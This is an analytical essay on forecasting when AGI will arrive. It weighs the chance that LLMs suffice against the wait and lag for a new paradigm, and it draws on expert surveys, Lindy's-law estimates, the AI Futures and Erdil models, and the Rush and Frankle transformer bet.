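Byrnes replied that in 2018 the idea of LLMs was little more than a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously, and leading AI systems could not pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into LLMs, researchers had written about 40,000 papers on them, and the models could pass doctoral exams in every field. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. He thought a sensible starting estimate was about a 50% chance that the next paradigm would need seven years or less.

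Bouchard answered that LLMs had not become AGI after seven years, so they could not show that seven years was enough. Even people who expected LLMs to become AGI in another two to seven years were implying a total of nine to fourteen years. Byrnes, who doesn't think LLMs will ever become AGI, said he had offered the example only as evidence that a lot can happen in seven years. He thought the burden of proof was on Bouchard, who had made the confident claim.

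Bouchard conceded that the claim rested on intuition but gave some reasons. Backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, dates from 1970 by Bouchard's account and took 41 years to reach its breakthrough in image recognition. Researchers with unusual ideas also struggle to get funding. The inventors of the main alternatives expected longer lags too. LeCun set out his research plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that reaching human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which is at least twelve years from the plan. Richard Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Bouchard treated even these dates as ambitions more than forecasts.

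Byrnes and Bouchard each chose an example that suited their case. LLMs are an unusually fast case, and for much of backpropagation's 41 years computers were too slow, which would not hold back a new method. The LLM example shows that seven years is not wildly optimistic, but it doesn't establish a 50% chance, because neither thought LLMs had reached AGI by 2025. A reasonable estimate lies between Byrnes's 50% and Bouchard's "extremely unlikely".

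They were also timing different periods. Bouchard counts seven years from an obscure paper. Byrnes predicts a change within two years of the new method first doing something that LLMs can't. Both would be right if a method spent ten years in obscurity and then took one year to transform AI.

### What a new method could reuse

Byrnes thinks the next paradigm could develop faster than LLMs did because the industry now has more computing power, better software and many more specialists. Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used programming libraries for AI, already existed in 2018. Byrnes replied that they had improved a lot since then, and that one addition to PyTorch in 2023 could double the speed of a program. Another participant objected that engineers had tuned most of this software for today's models, and that a new method would bring its own bottlenecks. Byrnes accepted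 this in part, but replied that Docker and Kubernetes, tools for running software across many computers, predate the deep learning boom and still benefited AI developers later.

How much carries over depends on how far the new method is from current ones:

| Existing resource | A new kind of neural network | A method outside deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Yes | Yes |
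| AI chips | Yes, if it performs similar calculations | Perhaps not, if it needs brain-like hardware |
| Tools for running and monitoring large jobs | Yes | Mostly |
| PyTorch and JAX | Yes | In part |
| Improvements designed for transformers | A few | Very few |
| Text and other human data | Yes, if it learns by imitation | Unclear |

Hardware is the most valuable item on this list. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in AI's effective computing power to three factors: each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Over five years, cheaper chips and higher spending multiply computing power about 740 times, and better algorithms multiply it about 240 times more. A new method that ran on the same chips would benefit from the 740-fold gain immediately, but it might need its own research to reproduce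 much of the 240-fold gain from algorithms.

This supports Alexander's claim that a new paradigm could skip most of the transformer's five-year lag, provided that scaling up was the main cause of that lag. But a new method would gain little from an available large cluster if it first needed years of refinement to use one well. Companies are also unlikely to take a cluster away from LLMs that are earning money until the new method has shown good results at a smaller scale.

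### Adding the wait and the lag

The lag matters most to forecasts for the next few years. Using Lindy's law with T = 9, these are the chances that researchers invent a transformer-sized advance after today and that its lag ends by a given date:

| Lag after invention | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 51% |
| 2 years | 25% | 47% |
| 5 years | 0% | 36% |
| 7 years | 0% | 25% |

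Alexander estimates a 25% chance that the next breakthrough will be invented within three years. If it then takes two years to have a large effect, there is a 25% chance of that effect within five years. If it takes five years, the 25% chance is within eight.

The zeros apply only to methods that nobody has invented yet. For a method that already exists, part of the lag has passed. If LeCun's 2022 plan contains the right idea, a seven-year lag would end in 2029, although his own estimate implies 2034 at the earliest. For the next five years, a forecaster who expects a long lag should pay most attention to methods already published, and to whether any of them is starting to do something that LLMs cannot.

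## How a forecaster can combine these views

The wait for a breakthrough and the lag after it matter only if AGI needs a new method. If LLMs can reach AGI without one, the date depends on how fast they keep improving. Nobody knows which is true, so a forecaster needs to estimate how likely each case is and when AGI would arrive in each.

### What experts have said

The most widely quoted figure is that 76% of respondents to a survey thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to a forum post by Teun van der Weij. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the survey in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, 67% of them from universities and 53% from North America. Van der Weij's post says 19% worked for companies.

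The 76% figure is a share of people, not the probability that LLMs will fall short, and "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance to one of them and a 40% chance to another. If the 76% gave scaling a 15% chance on average and everyone else gave it 80%, the average over the whole group would be 31%. If the doubters' average were 30% instead, the group's average would be 42%.

The wording can also be read in more than one way. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and reasoning models were at most six months old when people answered. Someone who saw reinforcement learning on LLMs as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI from the kind of model that companies sell today.

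In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, Demis Hassabis gave a roughly 50% chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left that need ...". Otherwise, he said, existing techniques would scale up to AGI "with some innovation", so even his optimistic case involves more than scaling. He could therefore agree with most of the AAAI respondents about scaling alone and still give LLMs a roughly even chance of reaching AGI.

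Forecasts that give a date can also mislead if the date is conditional on AGI arriving. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Someone might report this expert's date as 2050. But the expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, because it includes the 20% chance of no AGI this century.

Small differences in the question can change the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Asking about the same milestone in different ways moved the median by ten to fifteen years. Sarma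 and colleagues add that definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Why doubt about scaling does not imply a late date

The AAAI question did not include a date, so respondents who think LLMs lack something would have given the same answer whether they expected researchers to find it next year or next century. To conclude from "LLMs are not enough" that AGI is far away, a forecaster also has to argue that the missing method will take a long time to find.

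Some people who doubt LLMs still expect transformative AI soon. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts that transformers will never become transformative AI, but gives a range of only two to ten years for transformative AI to arrive. It argues that better LLMs will speed up the search for their replacement, so LLM progress shortens the wait.

A forecaster can also expect a late date without thinking that LLMs lack a particular method. In April 2025, for example, Erdil's median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years. His main reasons were that revenue growth usually slows, that AI research will run short of computing power and data, and that AI systems will need a great deal of computing power to do such work.

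### A forecast with two routes

Let w be the chance that LLM development will be enough for AGI. "Development" here includes additions that researchers are already making to LLMs, such as more reinforcement learning, better harnesses and ways to update the weights in use. A forecaster could draw the line elsewhere but has to keep it in the same place throughout. The chance of AGI by a given date is then

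P(AGI) = w × P(AGI if LLM development is enough) + (1 − w) × P(AGI if a new method is needed)

The following numbers for the end of 2032 are only an illustration. Suppose w is 0.5, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then if LLM development is enough. For the new method, use Lindy's formula from the transformer, with T = 9. The end of 2032 is about six years away, so a method with a two-year lag has to appear within four years. That has a chance of 4/(9 + 4), or 31%. The total is

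0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 31% = 45%

If the lag is five years, the method has to appear within one year. That has a 1/10 chance, so the total falls to 35%. A forecaster who forgets that AGI could come from a new method gets 30%.

The cost of forgetting it depends on w:

| Chance that LLM development is enough (w) | New method, 2-year lag | New method, 5-year lag | New method ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
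| 50% | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| 80% | 54% | 50% | 48% |

Ignoring new methods distorts a forecast most for people who are sceptical about LLMs. A sceptic who sets w at 20% and considers only LLMs gets 12%, a third of the figure that includes a new method with a short lag. The table also shows that the dispute about LLMs affects the date less than its intensity suggests. With a two-year lag, raising w from 20% to 80% adds only 17 percentage points.

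The earlier positions fit this formula. Astral Codex Ten argues that a new paradigm would start where LLMs stop and improve at the same rate, which implies that both routes have about the same timing. In that case w makes no difference, and the answer is 60% whether or not LLMs are enough. Steven Byrnes puts w near zero, so his forecast depends almost entirely on when researchers find his algorithm.

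The 31% figure for a new method rests on the generous assumption that any advance as large as the transformer would be the right one. If only half of such advances would be, the chance falls to 4/22, or 18%, and the total to 39%. If AGI needs two such advances, the total is 35%. But the 31% figure may also be too low. If LLMs double the rate at which researchers make breakthroughs, the chance rises to 47% and the total to 54%.

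A forecaster should also allow for LLMs that cannot become AGI themselves but can automate most AI research, and would then find whatever was missing. In the formula, this outcome falls under "new method", but the time it takes would have little to do with the transformer's age. Anyone who thinks this outcome likely should give it a separate term with its own timing.

### Counting the same breakthrough twice

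Forecasters usually get figures like the 60% in the example by extending a trend. This is a problem because past breakthroughs helped produce that trend.

Suppose the best AI score on some test has risen by 100 points in ten years. Ordinary improvements added 70 points, and two breakthroughs added 15 each. There are several ways to forecast the next ten years:

| Forecast | Expected gain |
|---|---|
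| Extend the whole trend | 100 |
| Extend the whole trend, then add two breakthroughs | 130 |
| Extend only the ordinary improvements, then add two breakthroughs | 100 |
| Extend only the ordinary improvements | 70 |

The forecast of 130 is wrong because it counts breakthroughs twice. Extending a trend of 10 points a year already assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the usual rate. Adding another one on top of the trend makes sense only if it would be larger than earlier ones or come sooner than usual.

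Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. If a forecaster gets 60% by extending the whole trend, that figure already includes the chance that LLMs will stall and something will replace them, as happened with earlier methods, so it is a forecast for AGI by any route. Multiplying it by w, as though it applied only if LLMs were enough, discounts for the missing method twice. In the example above, this would wrongly turn 60% into 45%.

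Lindy's law makes the error easy to miss because it can apply to two different things. The last section used it to estimate the wait for the next paradigm, while *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses it to estimate how long the trend itself will continue. That trend already includes researchers finding new sources of data whenever the old ones run short. A forecaster can use either version, but using the law to extend the trend and then again to add new paradigms to it counts the paradigms twice.

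### How the AI Futures model treats new paradigms

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI. The group calls this milestone the Automated Coder. The model extends METR's time horizons and uses a guess at how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Later stages cover research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and the self-improvement that might follow.

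The model has no separate term for new paradigms, though Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, wonders whether to give them a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. A forecaster therefore accounts for new paradigms through the choice of slope. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if successive doublings of the horizon get easier. If the horizon instead grows at a steady long-run rate, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034. If it doubles about every four months, as it has since 2024, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

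Most of the gap between 2030 and 2034 depends on how the forecaster treats a single breakthrough. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely reason for the speed-up since 2024 is that companies began to use far more reinforcement learning, which they can't keep expanding at the same pace. He therefore leaned toward expecting growth to fall back to its long-run average. A forecaster who extends the four-month trend already assumes that developers will keep finding gains as large as those from reinforcement learning, so adding a chance of another such breakthrough would count it twice. The long-run average is a safer base, although it too includes some gains from earlier advances.

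In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared in the Epoch Capabilities Index by June 2026, which is mild evidence for the steeper slope.

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most supposed limits of LLMs, but he thinks continual learning and the amount of data that models need could be real ones. He is not sure that either has to be solved before AI can automate AI research. Companies could regularly update a model's weights using data from all its deployed copies, which might make up for both weaknesses. He would expect the paradigm shifts to come soon after research sped up. His forecast is therefore one in which LLMs find what they lack, and it can be early even if w is low.

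Both of the model's main forecasters then adjusted their dates by judgement. Kokotajlo added a year, for a median of 2030, and left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of data, and his 90th percentile is 2085. Part of that long tail presumably reflects scenarios in which LLMs stall, so a reader who delays Lifland's dates further because LLMs may need a breakthrough could be counting the same risk twice.

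### Erdil's revenue forecast

Erdil extends the revenue trend of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, to estimate when its yearly revenue would equal the value of the work that AI would have to do. To value that work, he starts with the US, where labour receives about 60% of output and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. Those jobs are worth about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be around $30 trillion, which Erdil lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

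If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would get there in seven to eight years. Erdil thinks growth will slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year through the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes one year. At a constant growth rate, all seven doublings take seven years. If the rate falls by 30% with each doubling, they take 26 years, including 8.5 years for the seventh.

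He checks the result against computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. The two methods agree only roughly, since estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain and $10 trillion is an enormous sum.

Erdil's forecast also has no term for breakthroughs. Chatbots and reasoning models both increased demand for chips, so Nvidia's past growth already reflects them. The slowdown he expects covers anything that might reduce growth, including a failure of LLMs to improve. Adding time to his 20-year estimate to account for a missing method would count that failure twice. He does allow for faster progress, giving a 30% chance that AI will do all remote work within ten years and about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade, algorithms will improve ten times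 faster for several months without much new hardware.

So far Nvidia has grown faster than Erdil's preferred forecast implies. He noted in 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen by $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, or $80 billion a year. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) puts revenue for the quarter to July 26, 2026 at $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, which is an annualised gain of almost $200 billion. If revenue kept doubling at that pace, it would reach $20 trillion in about five and a half years. But the internet companies managed ten years of fast growth, so one year is weak evidence that Nvidia's will last.

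The AI Futures group made a similar calculation using the revenue of the leading AI companies, which it estimated at $20 billion and growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the companies would earn $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, by the end of 2031. The gap between this date and Erdil's 20 years comes mainly from different assumptions about how much growth will slow.

### If paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict

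Genewein and colleagues expect effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, to grow at least tenfold a year, or at least 1,000-fold in three years. They treat paradigm shifts, which they consider nearly impossible to predict, as a separate path. Keeping these breakthroughs out of the trend avoids counting them twice.

Adding new breakthroughs to the past trend works if breakthroughs contributed little to that trend. Genewein and colleagues attribute the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues, however, traced most of the gain in language models to a few innovations whose benefit grows with scale, above all the transformer. Over ten years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency about 59,000 times. If one breakthrough supplied a factor of 10, everything else improved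 efficiency 2.4-fold a year, but if it supplied a factor of 1,000, everything else improved it only 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who wants to add new breakthroughs separately should start from one of these lower rates.

If Genewein and colleagues are right, no forecaster can predict the year of the next paradigm shift or the idea that will cause it. The shift may still be likely, though, and leaving it out of a forecast gives it a probability of zero. A broad estimate, such as the Lindy estimate of a 31% chance within four years, is better, provided the forecaster treats it as a statement of ignorance and tries several other values.

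### The transformer wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, made a bet on one small part of this dispute. The bet, called "Is Attention All You Need?" after the paper that introduced the transformer, resolves on January 1, 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the best results in most benchmarked language tasks on that date. Otherwise, Rush wins.

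MLSys' *Do we need Attention?*, the abstract of a talk by Rush that the bet inspired, calls the bet an "off-hand wager". Rush told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he took his side because he was optimistic about science and interested in S4, a design that doesn't use attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer relates each piece of text to the others, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. *The End of Transformers?*, by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), surveys the many attempts to avoid this growth in work, including hybrids that combine attention with other designs.

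By October 2022, Rush expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes to the design. Chip makers then build their hardware around transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to try. A better design could therefore exist and still not replace transformers in time.

The terms are loose. Rush did not know whether a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise, would count as a transformer if transformer blocks did most of its computation. A trader in Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* reported Rush as saying that mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of a network, count if those parts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the answer is not clear.

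Frankle's chance on the market was 64% in April 2026. The forecast for the same proposition on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) was 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. Uncertainty about hybrids and the small number of people involved may each explain part of the gap. Rush and Frankle had not yet settled the bet in October 2026, and the leading models are still LLMs.

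A win for Frankle should barely change w, because believers and sceptics both expect it. If a win is 97% likely when LLM development is enough and 92% likely when it isn't, a win would raise w from 50% to 51%, while a loss would lower it to 27%. The bet also concerns only the design of the network, so a transformer trained by an entirely new learning method would count as a win for Frankle, even if that method were the advance sceptics had called for.

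Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* comes closer to w and stood at 44% in February 2026. But it has the same weakness, and it also depends on which kind of system reaches AGI first. Another kind of system might reach AGI before LLMs do, even if LLMs are capable of reaching it.

### Observations that should change the forecast

Some observations bear on w, and others only on the timing:

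| Observation | Change to the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation of LLMs needs fewer examples to learn unfamiliar tasks | Raise w | Sceptics think efficient learning is what LLMs lack |
| Several record-setting models in a row fall well below the trend while spending keeps growing | Lower w, and expect AGI from LLMs later | More computing would no longer buy the usual gains |
| An LLM keeps improving at one job for six months without losing other skills | Raise w, and expect AGI from LLMs sooner | Continual learning would have arrived as an addition to LLMs |
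| LLMs stop improving on a long task after a few hours, while people continue to make progress | Lower w | The models would be failing to build on their own work |
| A new learning method's advantage over transformers grows with each larger training run | Expect AGI from a new method sooner | Much of the wait would be over, and existing data centres could shorten the lag |
| A leading company trains its main model with a new method | Expect AGI from a new method sooner | Companies have little reason to take this risk without strong test results |
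| AI-written research regularly passes blind review by experts | Expect AGI sooner by either route | AI could improve LLMs and help to find a replacement |
| AI finishes software projects lasting several weeks without help | Expect AGI sooner by either route, and raise w slightly | Engineering would hold back research less, and LLMs would have shown they can sustain long work |
| AI companies' revenue at least quadruples in 2026 | Expect AGI sooner | Customers would be finding more work that AI can do, and paying for more computing |
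| AI companies' revenue only doubles in 2026, or grows less | Expect AGI later | The slowdown that Erdil predicts would have begun |

The revenue thresholds come from Kokotajlo. He also wants regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and would rather extrapolate from those than from time horizons. Sarma and colleagues suggest the software projects among the triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far off, along with AI automating more than half of AI research. Smaller signs deserve less weight. For instance, the publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Large companies explore many ideas they never use, so this shows interest more than progress.

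Even strong evidence changes the final forecast less than it changes w. Suppose a result is three times as likely if LLM development is enough as it is if a new method is needed. Seeing that result raises w from 50% to 75%, but it raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 only from 45% to 53%, because a new method could also have produced AGI by then.

Several observations may also have the same cause. One very good model could set benchmark records, raise revenue and speed up programmers within a few months. If each of these were twice as likely when LLM development is enough as when it isn't, a forecaster who treated them as independent would raise w from 50% to 89%. If all three merely reflect the one model, w should rise only to 67%.

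The forecast should fall as time passes without an advance comparable to the transformer. If none has appeared by the end of 2028, T will be 11, and a method with a two-year lag will have to appear within the next two years to matter by the end of 2032. The chance of that will have fallen from 31% to 15%.
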